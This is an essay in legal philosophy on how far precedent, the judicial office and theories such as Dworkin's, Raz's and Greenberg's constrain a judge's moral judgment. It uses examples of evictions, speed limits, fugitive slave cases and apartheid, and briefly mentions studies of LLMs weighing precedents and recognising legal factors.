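*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested how precedents affect models that receive ordinary case descriptions instead of lists of factors. The models decided fictional refund, warranty and claim requests using written policies and similar past cases. In close calls, the recorded outcomes of the past cases pulled all three models towards the same outcome. In the two models tested for both effects, the facts of the past cases pushed decisions the other way. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the recorded outcomes shifted decisions by tens of points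 when the past cases were close variants of the request, and by much less when they were variants of a different request under the same policy.

Closer cases had more influence, which is reassuring, but precedent does not bind this way in Horty's formal model. There, a past decision either controls a new case or leaves it open, depending on the facts. A model pulled towards past outcomes could repeat a wrong decision in a case that it could properly have distinguished.

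### Who chooses the factors

A more basic objection is that deciding what counts as a factor already requires moral judgment. The model takes the facts and reasons of past cases as given. In the tenancy example, I counted the tenant's young child as a factor, but a judge who thinks only the parties' conduct matters would leave the child out. A judge who dislikes the heating ruling could look for something new on the landlord's side, such as an elderly mother who needs the flat. Any two cases differ in countless ways, so a judge who is free to treat any difference as a factor can avoid following any precedent.

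Judges also have to decide how broadly to describe a factor. In a well-known case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail, and the court held the manufacturer liable. The ginger beer could be described as a drink, an article for human use, or a thing that could cause injury if made carelessly. Each description extends the precedent to a different range of products.

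Horty has a partial answer, because he also applies his model to vague terms. Past rulings on what counts as "broken" heating could restrict a judge deciding whether heating with a faulty thermostat is broken. But those rulings would need factors of their own, and at some point the judge must recognise a factor without a precedent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers two further replies. The first is that an earlier court's reasoning usually supports one level of description over others, so the later judge does not choose the level alone. The second is that she must treat the precedent as correct when she distinguishes it. Even if she thinks the first trust decision was wrong, she cannot distinguish it merely because the new case involves land and the old one involved shares. The difference must give the recipient a better argument than the one that failed before. Alexander doubts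 that judges can generally make such comparisons. They do seem difficult when the judge thinks the losing argument was the better one, because she must then assess the new argument using a ranking she rejects.

Lawyers can also agree on a list of factors in advance. Legal experts drew CATO's list from decided cases, and people with very different politics could probably accept that a company's security measures help its claim to a trade secret. People need less moral agreement to accept that a fact matters than to decide how much it matters. A list for evictions would be more contentious than one for trade secrets, though.

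Language models can recognise factors that experts have already defined. Zhang and Ashley found that a simple classifier could detect each of the 26 factors almost perfectly from the internal activity of three small models as they read short passages. A classifier that used only words and pairs of words did nearly as well, so the result does not show that the models represent the legal ideas separately from their usual wording. The experiment also did not test whether the models could decide which facts ought to be factors.

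A judge who introduces a new factor commits herself to how she ranks it. If she evicts a tenant with broken heating because the landlord's elderly mother needs the flat, later courts must also rank the mother's need above the broken heating. The judge must accept that ranking even if she has no sympathy for the next landlord whose elderly mother needs a flat, unless she can find another new factor to distinguish the case.

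## How the judge's office limits moral judgment

A trial judge may have to follow a precedent that a judge on a higher court could overrule. Both judges work from the same statutes and precedents, so the difference must come from their offices. Legal materials help determine the right legal answer to a dispute, while an office determines who may give that answer, on what kinds of grounds, and who can correct it.

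### Powers, reasons and promises

*Are Judges Morally Obligated to Apply the Law?* gives the example of an impoverished, elderly widow who has missed her rent payments and whom the law may require a judge to evict. A neighbour who pities her could pay the rent, and a city council could offer her a cheaper flat. The judge has no such powers, because her jurisdiction (the disputes she may hear and the orders she may make) covers very little beyond the landlord's claim and the widow's defence.

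Deference to the legislature also limits the judge. She may think that the law should protect elderly tenants and also think that the choice belongs to lawmakers. The lower court took this position in Elmer's case when it declined to add a bar on murderers to the inheritance statutes.

A judge must also give public reasons, which the losing side can attack on appeal. She cannot give sympathy for a widow as her reason, for example. These duties help other people check her decision, but they restrict the reasons she can defend more than the motives she acts on. Goldsworthy (2011) cites two explanations of why judges hide their own lawmaking in *Should Judges Covertly Disobey the Law to Prevent Injustice*, a review of work on judicial disobedience. Martin Shapiro thought they do it because losing parties accept defeat more readily if the law seems to require it, and Jerome Frank thought judges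 deceive themselves. Appeals also end at the highest court, where a judge's moral views can have the most effect.

The oath of office is a promise to uphold the law, so it might give the judge a personal moral reason to do so. Reeves observes that a strong moral duty of fidelity to law would normally let judges ignore moral concerns that the law does not recognise. Yet scholars have given that duty little attention. Steven Burton spends only five pages of his book on the ethics of judging on the duty's moral basis.

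### Rights and collective goals

The office also limits the kind of argument a judge may use, if Dworkin is right that judges should decide on principle (individual rights) and leave policy (collective goals) to legislatures. In one English case he discusses in *Hard Cases*, workmen carelessly cut a power cable and a steelworks had to shut down. Dworkin thought the court should decide whether the steel company had a right to compensation for its lost profits, and leave lawmakers to decide whether making factories or contractors bear such losses would be better for the economy.

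He gave two main reasons. First, policy requires compromise among many interests, which elected politicians are better placed to make. Second, it is unfair to take money from a defendant under a duty that the court invented after the event. Neither objection has much force if the winner already had a right to win. Rights also require more consistency than policies do. A government may subsidise one aircraft maker and not the next, but a court that compensates one injured pedestrian needs a reason to refuse another.

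The rule excludes some reasons that a free ethical agent could weigh. A judge may not let the widow stay on the ground that evictions increase homelessness and public spending, unless a statute requires her to consider such effects. But she may consider whether tenants have a right not to lose their homes over small debts, and her moral views will influence her answer. Bernard Williams, reviewing Dworkin in the London Review of Books, endorsed Brian Barry's complaint that Dworkin's terms are slanted because they suggest that anyone who argues from consequences has abandoned principle for opportunistic politics.

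Judges may also need moral judgment to work out the limits of their office. Richard Posner, an American judge and scholar, argued that the Supreme Court's 1997 case on assisted suicide did not raise a moral question, because the Court had only to decide whether to take the issue away from state legislatures. Dworkin replied that how to distribute power, and when to limit it for the sake of rights, is a moral question. Dworkin seems right, but the limits can still constrain a judge. She may need a moral argument to decide that abortion or assisted suicide is a matter for the legislature, and then have to accept a law she would have voted against.

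### Reasoning in a society's name

Since judges must leave out so much, they may miss moral points that other people would see. Waldron (2009), in *Judges as moral reasoners*, uses this possibility against the common argument that courts should be able to strike down legislation because judges are better at moral reasoning than politicians. Waldron thinks judges only superficially resemble philosophers in a seminar. Both define their terms and answer objections, but a judge's premises often come from texts, and a contrary precedent can stop a good moral argument halfway. Judges also cannot finish the legal reasoning before starting the moral reasoning, because the two mix at every stage.

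He considers the objection that moral philosophers accept similar constraints. In reflective equilibrium, they adjust their general principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two agree. But a philosopher may give up any principle or judgment, whereas a judge may not drop an inconvenient line of precedent.

Waldron's main example is abortion. The Supreme Court's opinion in *Roe v. Wade* runs to about fifty pages, but only a couple of paragraphs discuss the moral importance of reproductive rights, and a few more discuss the status of the fetus, mostly to show that opinions differ. Much of the rest reviews case law, doctrine and history. When the British House of Commons debated abortion in 1966, members of both main parties argued directly about the moral questions, on both sides, for roughly a hundred pages of the official record. One opinion and one debate cannot establish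 how courts and parliaments generally reason, and Waldron admits that real legislatures may be far more ramshackle. The comparison shows that a court can settle a moral issue while devoting little of its opinion to the moral arguments.

Waldron does not blame the judges for this. A voter only has to work out her own view, but a judge decides for millions of people who disagree, and has some duty to respect those of their views that have become law. It would be wrong for the judge to announce "what I would do, morally, if I ruled the world." Legislators also decide for everyone, but they debate rival opinions and then vote as equals, so each can argue from conscience without imposing it on the country. A judge who reasoned the same way would have a legislator's freedom without having to win a vote among elected representatives.

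Sadurski (2009), one of three scholars who replied in the same journal, denied in *Rights and moral reasoning* that questions about rights are more moral than other public decisions. He thought the best case for judges was their practice with "moral thought experiments," in which they test a principle on the facts of a particular dispute, but he saw no reason to prefer this to abstract reasoning. In an earlier working paper, Sadurski (2007) suggested that deliberate abstraction may do more for impartiality and equality. A judge who meets the widow in court may notice a hardship that legislators overlooked, but may also forget the tenants who will pay higher rents because landlords fear bad debts.

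*Refining the question about judges' moral capacity* (Waldron, 2008) answers the other two replies, from Dyzenhaus and Olivier Beaud. Dyzenhaus insisted that the question concerns institutions and their procedures. Waldron agreed, but thought this only put the question in a more complicated setting. Beaud pointed out that people usually ask the question only in common-law countries. Waldron replied that judges in civil-law countries also reason morally, though the esoteric style of their judgments hides it, and that they should be more candid about it.

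### The judges who returned fugitive slaves

A judge's role is hardest to defend when it requires her to enforce a law she thinks wicked. In *Justice Accused* (1975), the American legal scholar Robert Cover studied judges in the Northern states before the Civil War. Many said they opposed slavery, yet they enforced the Fugitive Slave Acts of 1793 and 1850. The Constitution itself required the return of anyone who had escaped from "service or labour" owed in another state. One Connecticut judge, whom Waldron quotes, wrote in 1837 that as a man he might admit that slavery was immoral, but as a jurist he had to look to "that standard of morality, which the law prescribes."

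The most eminent of these judges was Joseph Story of the United States Supreme Court. In *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842), Story upheld the 1793 Act and struck down a Pennsylvania law that gave suspected fugitives some basic procedural rights, as Levinson (2007) recounts in *Hercules, Abraham Lincoln, the United States Constitution, and the Problem of Slavery*.

Cover noticed that such judges dealt with the conflict by playing up what the country stood to lose if judges disobeyed, describing their own task as more mechanical than usual, and placing the responsibility on whoever had made the law. "The judicial conscience is an artful dodger," he wrote. Waldron stresses that Cover criticised them mainly for overlooking legal arguments that were open to them, and not simply for failing to follow their consciences. Their readiness to act against their own moral views was partly a failure to look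 hard enough at the law, so it does not prove that the law bound them.

Dworkin reviewed the book in *The Law of the Slave-Catchers* (1975) and blamed the judges' theory of law. They thought that once the texts were clear, the law provided no further grounds for a decision. Dworkin argued that the structure of the Constitution presupposed a conception of individual freedom opposed to slavery, a standard of fair procedure that the Acts violated, and a form of federalism that let states protect people within their borders. He considered these principles more central to American law than the political compromise over slavery. Judges who relied on them could have refused to send many people back.

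His argument about procedure is the strongest. Levinson quotes his description of the 1850 Act, under which the official who heard the case earned a higher fee for sending the person back. There was no jury, and the accused could not contest whether he was a slave, because the Act left that question to the slave state. The constitutional clause covered only people who actually owed service, so a judge could have insisted on a fair hearing on that question without defying the clause. Such a hearing would have protected free people whom slave-catchers had seized, but not someone whose owner could prove a claim.

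Dworkin's other principles would have led judges to go much further. In an exchange in The New York Review of Books, one writer held that judges would have exceeded their authority by trying to abolish slavery before the Civil War. Another replied that Dworkin's ideal of integrity committed judges to declaring slavery unconstitutional even then.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie objected to this freedom in *The Third Theory of Law* (1977). He thought Dworkin's approach would reopen questions lawyers regarded as settled, apply very general principles to every specific dispute, and encourage judges to rely on their own views about a supposedly objective morality. Judges would make more law while saying they had found it. Defenders of slavery could use the same freedom. In *Dred Scott* (1857), the Supreme Court relied on the constitutional protection of property to strike down a federal ban on slavery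 in some of the western territories. Dworkin could say that the Court interpreted the Constitution badly, but the majority would have rejected his interpretation as a bad one too.

### What the law is and whether to enforce it

Dworkin later relied less on the claim that the law, properly read, favored the fugitives, and more on the distinction in *Law's Empire* between the grounds of law (what makes a statement of law true) and its force (its power to justify coercion). Dyzenhaus retells Dworkin's analogy. An employer promises a friend who works for him that he will fire another employee. To work out what the promise covers, one may have to consider the two men's bad idea of friendship, but any reason to keep the promise has to come from the morality of promising. In the same way, the principles that reveal what a wicked statute requires need not give a judge any reason to enforce it.

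On this later view, the Fugitive Slave Acts were valid law but too unjust to enforce. Dworkin thought the American system was legitimate enough that its enactments generally created obligations, so the slaveholders' claims had some moral weight, but human rights outweighed them. He thought Nazi edicts had no moral force, and a judge who had to apply one faced only a prudential dilemma. Hart reached a similar practical conclusion from positivism. By 1961 he thought a judge could say, "This is law; but it is too iniquitous to be applied or obeyed."

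A judge can therefore be constrained in deciding what the law is but have much more freedom in deciding whether to enforce it. The second decision comes close to free ethical judgment, though she must still consider the people who rely on the courts and the value of having laws at all. Whether to enforce the law is usually so obvious that she never considers the question.

### Apply, reinterpret, refuse or resign

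In 1984, under apartheid, the South African law professor Raymond Wacks, who accepted Dworkin's theory, urged the country's liberal judges to resign. As Dyzenhaus reports, Wacks thought that white supremacy now best explained South African law and so had to guide judges even in hard cases. Raz used the same example to object to Dworkin's theory. John Dugard, another South African law professor, replied to Wacks that the country's older common law still contained principles of liberty that judges could use when they read apartheid statutes.

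In the 1982 case *S v Govender*, an Indian woman appealed after a magistrate convicted her of living in a part of Johannesburg reserved for whites and ordered her to leave her home. An appeal judge who hated the law could have responded in four ways.

The judge could have applied the law by treating eviction as the automatic result of the conviction and upholding the order, perhaps with a protest. Dyzenhaus argues that such a protest can rest on legal as well as moral grounds. If the law treats people as responsible agents for some purposes but not for others, the judge can point to a conflict within the law. British judges do something similar when they declare a statute incompatible with human rights. The statute remains in force unless Parliament amends it, so a tenant in Mrs Govender's position would still lose her home.

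Richard Goldstone, who heard the appeal, reinterpreted the statute. Because it provided that a court "may" order eviction, he held that magistrates had to consider the hardship involved and whether the person had anywhere else to live. He set the order aside, and such evictions became rare. Other lawyers could check his reasoning against the text. But Parliament could have replaced "may" with "must", and a judge who then claimed to find the same discretion would have been lying about the law.

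A judge can *openly refuse*, stating that the law requires eviction but declining to order it. This is candid, but a higher court can reverse the decision and the judge may lose the job. Goldsworthy mentions a modern example, the California appeal judge J. Anthony Kline, who declared that he would not obey the law in one case.

A judge who resigns avoids doing the injustice personally, but Mrs Govender's case goes to another judge. Dworkin thought resignation would "ordinarily be of little help." It could do more if many judges resigned together, because a government that claims to rule by law needs respectable courts. For the same reason, a liberal judge who stays may help keep an unjust system going.

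*Govender* is good evidence against Wacks's claim that white supremacy had to fill every gap in the law. Dyzenhaus thinks such openings are more than luck. He draws on Fuller's argument that law must meet certain formal standards, such as being general, public and clear. Rulers who want to deny people's dignity must then either write this openly into a statute or give officials powers that no court can review. Where they do neither, judges can read the statute as if lawmakers respected those standards. Hart replied to Fuller that the standards are compatible with "very great iniquity," and apartheid's lawmakers were often willing to be explicit. So a judge deciding whether to stay faces a question the law does not answer. The judge would have to estimate how often statutes leave room for a decision like Goldstone's, and whether that good outweighs the respectability the judge lends to the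 courts.

### Whether the role gives a moral reason

These judges faced extreme injustice under slavery and apartheid. In *Limits of Legality* (2010), the American philosopher Jeffrey Brand-Ballard considers milder injustices in reasonably just states. He focuses on judges who know that the law requires an unjust result, as it may in the widow's eviction. He sets aside cases where the law is unclear or where a court may lawfully overrule a precedent.

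Brand-Ballard starts from the fact that judges use force. People may not normally drag a widow from her home, but the law makes an exception for officials. Macfarlane (2010) explains that, in Brand-Ballard's view, most people take this exception too far by assuming that an official has no moral reason to refrain from force the law requires. Brand-Ballard calls this the undermining principle and rejects it, so the widow's hardship remains a reason not to evict her. He also points out that the law often requires judges to treat others unjustly but rarely requires this of ordinary citizens. The office therefore gives a judge moral reasons to disobey the law that most citizens never have.

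He examines the oath, the duty to obey the law and other supposed reasons for judges to apply the law, and concludes that they do not always give a judge a moral reason to apply it or step aside. He seems right about the oath. Promising the state to wrong a widow does not make it permissible to wrong her, although landlords and others can rely on the promise.

Brand-Ballard finds a better reason in the effect on other judges. According to Goldsworthy, Brand-Ballard distinguishes judges who can reliably recognise an unjust result from those who cannot. If reliable judges depart from the law too often, unreliable ones will copy them and depart from it even when its result is just. Suppose ten quiet departures by reliable judges prevent ten injustices and lead other judges to commit three. Ten more departures prevent another ten injustices, but by then the practice is conspicuous and leads other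 judges to commit fifteen, so the reliable judges should stop after the first ten.

Brand-Ballard calls this strategy selective optimization. Its awkward result is that the eleventh widow loses her home even though nothing about her or her landlord distinguishes her case from the tenth's. He also wants judges to hide what they are doing, because candour would encourage imitation and the reliable judges might lose their posts. Judges who followed this advice would give up both the duty to treat like cases alike and the duty to publish their real reasons.

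Goldsworthy doubts that the strategy would work. He imagines a court divided between liberals and conservatives, each group convinced that it is the reliable one. Colleagues are hard to fool, so each side would probably notice the other's departures and either expose them or retaliate with its own. No judge could gather enough information to calculate the effects. A cautious judge might end up with the conventional rule, "never deviate except to avoid truly extreme injustice." Waldron adds that people tend to lose their enthusiasm for judicial conscience when they imagine a racist judge following his own conscience.

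But Goldsworthy also reports that judges have always bent the law now and then for the sake of justice, and that the rule of law has survived. In Britain and other Commonwealth countries, lawyers of all political parties have long supported judges who resist statutes that stop courts from reviewing official decisions. Secret departures from the law seem less dangerous when nearly everyone who discovered them would approve, as they might if the injustice was extreme.

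A judge's role can give her a moral reason to act against her own judgment of a case, mainly because other people disagree with her and cannot easily tell whether she is a reliable judge. That reason was too weak to justify returning people to slavery. It is much stronger in an ordinary eviction in a democracy, where her certainty is no better evidence than a disagreeing colleague's and voters can change the law. Brand-Ballard himself accepts that lawmakers may have good reason to tell judges always to apply the law, even though judges do not always have good reason to obey. The judge in the widow's case should probably order the eviction, give the widow as much time to move as the law allows, and explain in the opinion why the legislature should change the law.

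## Whether legal judgment is itself a kind of moral judgment

A judge asked to evict a widow has to work out what the law requires and whether to apply it. Positivists treat the second question as moral, but they treat the first, at least in ordinary cases, as a question about what legislatures and courts have done. Late in his career, Dworkin came to think that both questions are moral, because he no longer regarded law and morality as separate systems. On this view, legal duties are a kind of moral duty. If this is right, the useful comparison is between two kinds of moral judgment.

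### One statute and two drivers

Suppose an elected legislature sets a limit of 35 miles an hour on a wide, straight road. Traffic engineers correctly told the legislators that 50 would be just as safe, but after an open debate a majority voted for 35. The statute adds that a court must not fine a driver who had "just cause" for speeding. One night the police stop two drivers doing 50. Ben is late for dinner and thinks the limit is silly. Ana is taking an injured neighbour to hospital. The judge who hears both cases agrees with Ben about the limit.

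In *The End of Jurisprudence*, Hershovitz (2015) starts with a sign near his house that sets the same limit and asks what gives drivers there a legal duty to obey it. A lawyer could point to the agency that chose the limit, then to the statute that authorised the agency, then to the state constitution. According to Hart, the constitution matters because legal officials share a practice of treating it as a source of law. Hart called the standard they share the rule of recognition. It exists because most officials use the same criteria to identify law and regard themselves as bound to use them, and no further rule makes it valid.

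Some positivists worry that Hart derives a duty from a description of what officials do, which David Hume thought impossible. According to Hershovitz, they most often respond that Ben's legal duty is a moral duty only from the law's point of view. Reporting such a duty is like reporting what Ben's grandmother thinks he ought to do, in that the report can be true even if he has no moral duty to do it.

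### Where positivists draw the line

Raz held that people can identify the law from its sources, such as statutes and rulings, without moral argument. In *On the Autonomy of Legal Reasoning*, Raz (1993) distinguished reasoning about what the law is from reasoning about how a court should decide a case according to law. The judge does the first kind of reasoning when she reads the statute and finds that the limit is 35. Raz thought that when the sources leave a question open, she usually reasons morally but has to adjust her conclusions to existing law. She may not let Ben off on the ground that 50 would have been a better limit.

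Raz also had an account of how a law changes people's reasons for acting. According to Moreso's summary in *On the Exclusionary Scope of Razian Reasons* (2024), a legal norm gives people a reason to do what it prescribes and an "exclusionary" reason not to act on the reasons against it. Suppose Ben gives three points to respecting the legislature's vote. He speeds on a night when he gives five points to reaching dinner on time, and obeys the speed limit on a night when dinner is worth only two. If the limit gives him an exclusionary reason, dinner doesn't count on either night and he keeps to 35 on both. Raz thought that only a legitimate authority can give people such reasons, though every legal system claims to.

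The words "just cause" seem to bring morality into the law. Inclusive positivists accept that they do, if officials in fact treat moral merit as a test of law. Hershovitz's examples are laws that forbid cruel punishment or guarantee equal protection. On the inclusive positivist view, if Ana had just cause, the law already protected her when the police stopped her, and a judge who fines her makes a legal mistake.

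In *Incorporation by Law*, Raz objected that this treats morality like foreign law. A statute can direct a court to apply the law of another country, which would otherwise have no bearing on the case. But morality already bears on what a judge ought to do, so it doesn't need the clause to make it apply. Raz thought such clauses instead prevent the law from excluding moral reasons. With only a limit of 35, the judge might have had to ignore the neighbour's injury, but the clause lets her consider it.

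On Raz's view, the legislature left the judge a moral question whose answer was not yet law, while inclusive positivists hold that the answer was law from the start. This dispute hardly affects how the judge reasons. Either way, she considers how badly hurt the neighbour was, whether an ambulance could have come in time and how much danger Ana caused. The dispute does affect whether the judge applied an existing right or created one, and what Ana can say on appeal about a wrong decision.

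### Legal duties as moral duties

Dworkin set out the one-system view in *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011). He treated law as the part of political morality that concerns rights people may enforce in court on demand, without new legislation. In an analogy that Waldron quotes, a parent is deciding whether to make a child keep a promise to a sibling. The parent may think that children should keep promises, but also has to consider how either parent handled similar cases before. As the parents work through such questions, they build up a special morality for the use of force in their family. Their reasons for deferring to the family's history are themselves moral, and include fair notice and a fair division of authority.

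Dworkin argued for the view on the grounds that the two-system picture is viciously circular. If law and morality are separate systems, he argued, any account of how they are related must come from one or the other, which begs the question. Greenberg (2016), in *The Moral Impact Theory, the Dependence View, and Natural Law*, calls this argument "extremely weak", although he shares much of its conclusion. He argues that how law and morality are related is a question about what makes legal facts true, and one would not expect to find the answer among legal or moral rules. Greenberg also thinks that Dworkin's definition, on which a duty is legal only if courts should enforce it, reverses the order of explanation. An important reason courts should not enforce the moral duty not to lie is that it isn't a legal duty, but Dworkin cannot give this reason under his definition.

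Greenberg himself proposes the moral impact theory, that legal obligations are the genuine obligations that the actions of legal institutions bring about. He contrasts these with "paper obligations", as when a sociologist reports that Jews are obliged not to eat meat with milk without taking a view on whether they really are. Many lawyers and philosophers assume that legal obligations are paper obligations, so that Ben's duty to drive at 35 consists in what the legal materials contain.

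On Greenberg's theory, the judge would have to ask what the statute changed. Before it passed, Ben had a moral duty not to endanger other people, but that duty did not specify a speed. The legislature then made a decision in which citizens could participate as equals, which gives Ben a democratic reason to comply. The police began to enforce the limit, and other drivers began to rely on it. If these changes gave Ben a genuine duty to keep to 35, that duty is the law.

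Some duties that result from official acts are clearly not legal duties. If a government endangers people, others may have a moral duty to help them or to resist the government. Greenberg excludes such cases by holding that a legal duty must come about in the "legally proper way." He thinks law is supposed to improve people's moral situation, so a duty that arises because the government made things worse does not qualify. He gives examples of the proper way but admits he has no complete account of it.

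The difference between this theory and Dworkin's earlier method matters for unwise laws. Greenberg explains in an earlier essay, *The Moral Impact Theory of Law* (2014), that when a statute supports two principles, Dworkin has judges ask which would be better to have. Greenberg thinks judges generally may not interpret a statute this way, and instead asks which duties its enactment actually produced. The judge may therefore be certain that 50 would be a better limit and still conclude, on moral grounds, that Ben had to drive at 35.

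Hershovitz goes further and rejects the question that Hart and Dworkin were debating. He sees no need for a separate realm of legal duties, because people manage similar practices without one. Suppose a rented beach house has a sign in the hall. If the sign reads "Leave your cares at the door," it gives guests no reason to do anything. If it forbids smoking, it probably creates a moral duty, because the owner has a right to decide whether people smoke there. Nobody thinks house rules also create a third kind of duty, distinct from moral and prudential ones. Hershovitz thinks law works the same way. Legal practices create moral duties at best, and people label some of these "legal." Schaus (2015), in *How To Think About Law as Morality*, reads Greenberg and Hershovitz as effectively agreeing, despite their differences, that people should view law as morality.

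In the drivers' cases, the theories sort the judge's work as follows.

| Theory | Is the limit 35? | Did Ana have just cause? | Should the judge apply the law to Ben? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raz's positivism | Legal question, answered from sources | Moral question that the statute leaves open | Moral question |
| Inclusive positivism | Legal question, answered from sources | Legal question, answered by moral argument | Moral question |
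| One-system view | Legal and moral question about what the enactment changed | Legal and moral question | Moral question, and on Dworkin's version its answer settles what the law is |

All of these views allow the judge to fine Ben, excuse Ana, and still think that the limit is unwise. Much of the dispute is therefore about which steps to call legal, and the one-system view does not by itself give judges more freedom. Under that view, a judge's freedom depends on how strong a moral reason people have to respect a vote that reached the wrong result.

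### When the statute and the traffic disagree

But the theories can give different results. Suppose the statute is unchanged, but the police have never stopped anyone doing less than 50, nearly everyone drives at that speed, and a car doing 35 causes dangerous overtaking. Greenberg discusses a case like this in the abstract. A statute picks out scheme A for solving some problem, but people settle on a slightly different scheme B, perhaps because a large company misread the text early on. Democratic reasons still favour A, while fairness and the need to solve the problem favour B. On his view, the law requires B if people are genuinely obligated, all things considered, to take part in it.

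This could mean that the law permits or even requires Ben to drive at about 50, although the statute sets the limit at 35. Most lawyers would say that the limit is 35 and that drivers ignore it. Greenberg replies that we already call what a text means its meaning, and that calling it an obligation is no clearer when nobody is really obliged. His reply has some force, but a driver who asks a lawyer for the speed limit wants to know what a court may fine her for, and the text is usually a better guide to that than a moral assessment of the traffic.

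Positivist critics object that lawyers seldom argue about the moral impact of a statute, and that they agree about the law far more often than they could if its content depended on contestable moral questions. They also doubt that law of this kind could settle disputes as well as it does. Greenberg's reply to the first objection is that the values that ultimately determine the law, including stability and respect for expectations, may make the ordinary meaning of statutes decisive in everyday practice. Lawyers could then look up the speed limit without any moral argument. This probably explains most of their agreement too. It also means that the theory rarely gives a surprising answer, and when it does, as on the congested road, few people could check it.

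*How Practices Make Principles, and How Principles Make Rules* (Berman 2022) develops Berman's earlier positivist account, in which social practices create the principles that determine legal rules. The practices need not amount to a consensus among judges, so law can exist even where judges disagree about whether to follow a statute's words or its authors' intentions. Morality helps determine the law only if the practices give it a role.

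Berman compares legal norms to the custom, in some communities of the American Midwest, that a guest should decline an offer twice before accepting. Such norms are real but only "thinly" normative, meaning they don't bind people unconditionally, as moral duties are supposed to. In this sense, Ben can have a legal duty to drive at 35 even if it isn't true that he ought to. This makes it easy to describe wicked laws. Hershovitz admits that it seems natural to say the Fugitive Slave Act obliged federal marshals to arrest people, and on Berman's account it could have done so. A one-system theorist has to explain that remark away. Greenberg mentions a variant of the one-system view on which legal duties are those that official acts would have created if the government had been fully legitimate, but even a perfectly legitimate government probably couldn't create a duty to return someone to slavery.

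Dyzenhaus reports that Dworkin thought the puzzle of evil law had almost no practical importance and was "close to a verbal dispute," because everyone agrees that judges should not enforce such laws. But the puzzle matters for comparing law with ethics. A judge who says that a wicked statute is law but refuses to apply it shows where her legal reasoning stopped and her moral objection began. The two are harder to tell apart if she says that the statute was never law. She could still make the difference clear by explaining what she thinks the statute's words require, but Dworkin's definition does not oblige her to.

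### What happens to past mistakes

Waldron thinks that Dworkin lost something when he adopted the one-system view. In *Law's Empire*, integrity gave judges a reason to keep faith with past decisions that was distinct from fairness and had to be balanced against it. *Justice for Hedgehogs* explains respect for the past by principles of fairness. It mentions political integrity directly only in an endnote, which reads to Waldron like an afterthought. Dworkin writes of "special structuring principles" about authority, precedent and reliance that distinguish law from the rest of morality, but he doesn't explain why a community needs a special morality with that structure.

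The change could affect a case like Ana's. Suppose that a year earlier another judge fined Carl, who had also sped to hospital with an injured passenger, on the ground that he could have waited for an ambulance. Ana could have waited too. Her judge thinks the ruling against Carl was wrong and is free to depart from it. Fair notice gives the judge little reason to repeat it, since leniency won't catch anyone unprepared. Integrity gives her a stronger reason, because the state would otherwise have punished Carl on a principle it refuses to apply to Ana. A fair division of authority between judges might give her some reason too, but Dworkin's late chapter doesn't settle how much. If the later theory has no place for integrity, Ana's judge is closer to making a free ethical judgment than she would be under Dworkin's 1986 theory.

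Waldron thinks Dworkin missed an opportunity the one-system view gave him to present integrity as what morality itself requires of people who share a community and disagree about justice. Waldron does not conclude that Dworkin should have given up the view.

The British legal theorist T. R. S. Allan argues that a judge cannot first measure how well a reading fits the legal record and only then ask whether it is just, because what a past decision contributes to the law depends on the principles that could justify it. His argument seems right about how far the ruling against Carl extends. Whether the ruling covers Ana depends on whether its point was to discourage amateur ambulances or to protect other drivers, and a judge has to choose between these partly on their merits. The argument seems less convincing about Carl's fine itself, which any theory of the law on just cause has to explain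 or treat as a mistake. If judges may discount a decision to the extent that they find it unjustifiable, fit will seldom keep them from the result they think is just.

Green (2011), in *Expanding Law's Empire*, accepts Dworkin's general method but thinks Dworkin relies too heavily on the principles of a particular community. Green holds that the point of law is to get correct moral answers to practical and political problems while showing people equal respect. He concludes that true propositions of law never conflict with what morality demands.

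This need not abolish unwise speed limits, because what morality demands depends partly on the fact that the legislature voted for 35. But when a judge's legal and moral conclusions differ, Raz's theory lets her say that the law requires something wrong. Under Green's, she has to suspect that she has misread the law or misjudged the morality of the case, and revise one conclusion until the two agree. So under Green's theory a judge can never knowingly carry out a legal duty that she believes to be wrong, all things considered, and can at most think that the legislature should have chosen differently.

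### The constraints on ethical judgment

The contrast between law and ethics also depends on how free ethical judgment is. Facts constrain it, and a person's past acts may too, though people who compare law and ethics sometimes write as if an ethical agent could do as he likes. If the engineers had been wrong about the road, Ben would be wrong about the speed limit, however sincerely he believed them. Hershovitz imagines having promised his wife that he will get no more speeding tickets. That promise might not require him to obey the limit exactly, but it probably rules out driving much faster.

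Ben also has to be consistent. Green gives the example of a man who believes that racism would be wrong even if biology predisposed people to it, but who condemns homosexuality because it is "unnatural." The first view assumes that biology does not settle what is right and the second assumes that it does, so he has to give up one of them. Green is equally critical of opinions people refuse to examine. He recalls that his father, who opposed using public resources to satisfy expensive tastes, would not consider whether some such tastes might resemble a disability. Green thinks his father's conclusion may be right, but that it has no value as a moral claim until his father can defend it.

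The best-known account of how such constraints work together is Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, which moral philosophers use to bring their principles and particular judgments into agreement. It starts from considered convictions, which are judgments a person forms calmly, with adequate information and no personal stake in the answer.

Suppose Ben defends his speeding on the principle that driving is wrong only when it hurts someone. He also firmly believes that a drunk driver who gets home safely has done wrong. These beliefs conflict, so he has to change one of them. He might decide that it is wrong to impose a serious risk even when nobody is hurt. He could then still defend driving at 50 on a safe road, but not just on the grounds that nobody was hurt.

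This is close to what Dworkin asks of judges. Ben's convictions take the place of the legal record, and his principles have to fit them and make sense of them. His method can also lead him to a conclusion he dislikes. So law cannot be special merely because legal judgment has to fit something or because it limits what a person may conclude.

The important difference, which Waldron drew between philosophers and judges, is that Ben may give up any of his convictions, while the judge cannot remove the vote for 35 from the statute book by changing her mind. She and a colleague with quite different morals also have to start from the same text, whereas two careful people with different convictions may each reach equilibrium and still disagree. Others can also check the judge's starting point more easily, because the statute is public and they have no way to look up how firmly Ben believes that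 the drunk driver did wrong, or whether he formed that belief without thinking of his own case.

### Other people's wrong decisions

The most promising account of what makes law special is that it gives weight to other people's past decisions even when they were wrong. Promises are partly similar, since a promise can bind a person to a choice that now looks mistaken. Waldron uses this comparison to explain how law could belong to morality. A promise changes what it is right to do now in a way that nobody could work out from the merits of the act alone, and so does a statute. Unlike a person's promises, however, most of the law that binds them comes from strangers.

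Like law, other parts of ethical life require people to respect others' mistakes. If the owner of the beach house wrongly thinks that one cigarette on the porch will ruin the curtains, guests should still not smoke there. In Dworkin's family, a parent who thinks the other parent's earlier decision about a child's promise was too strict may still have to take account of it.

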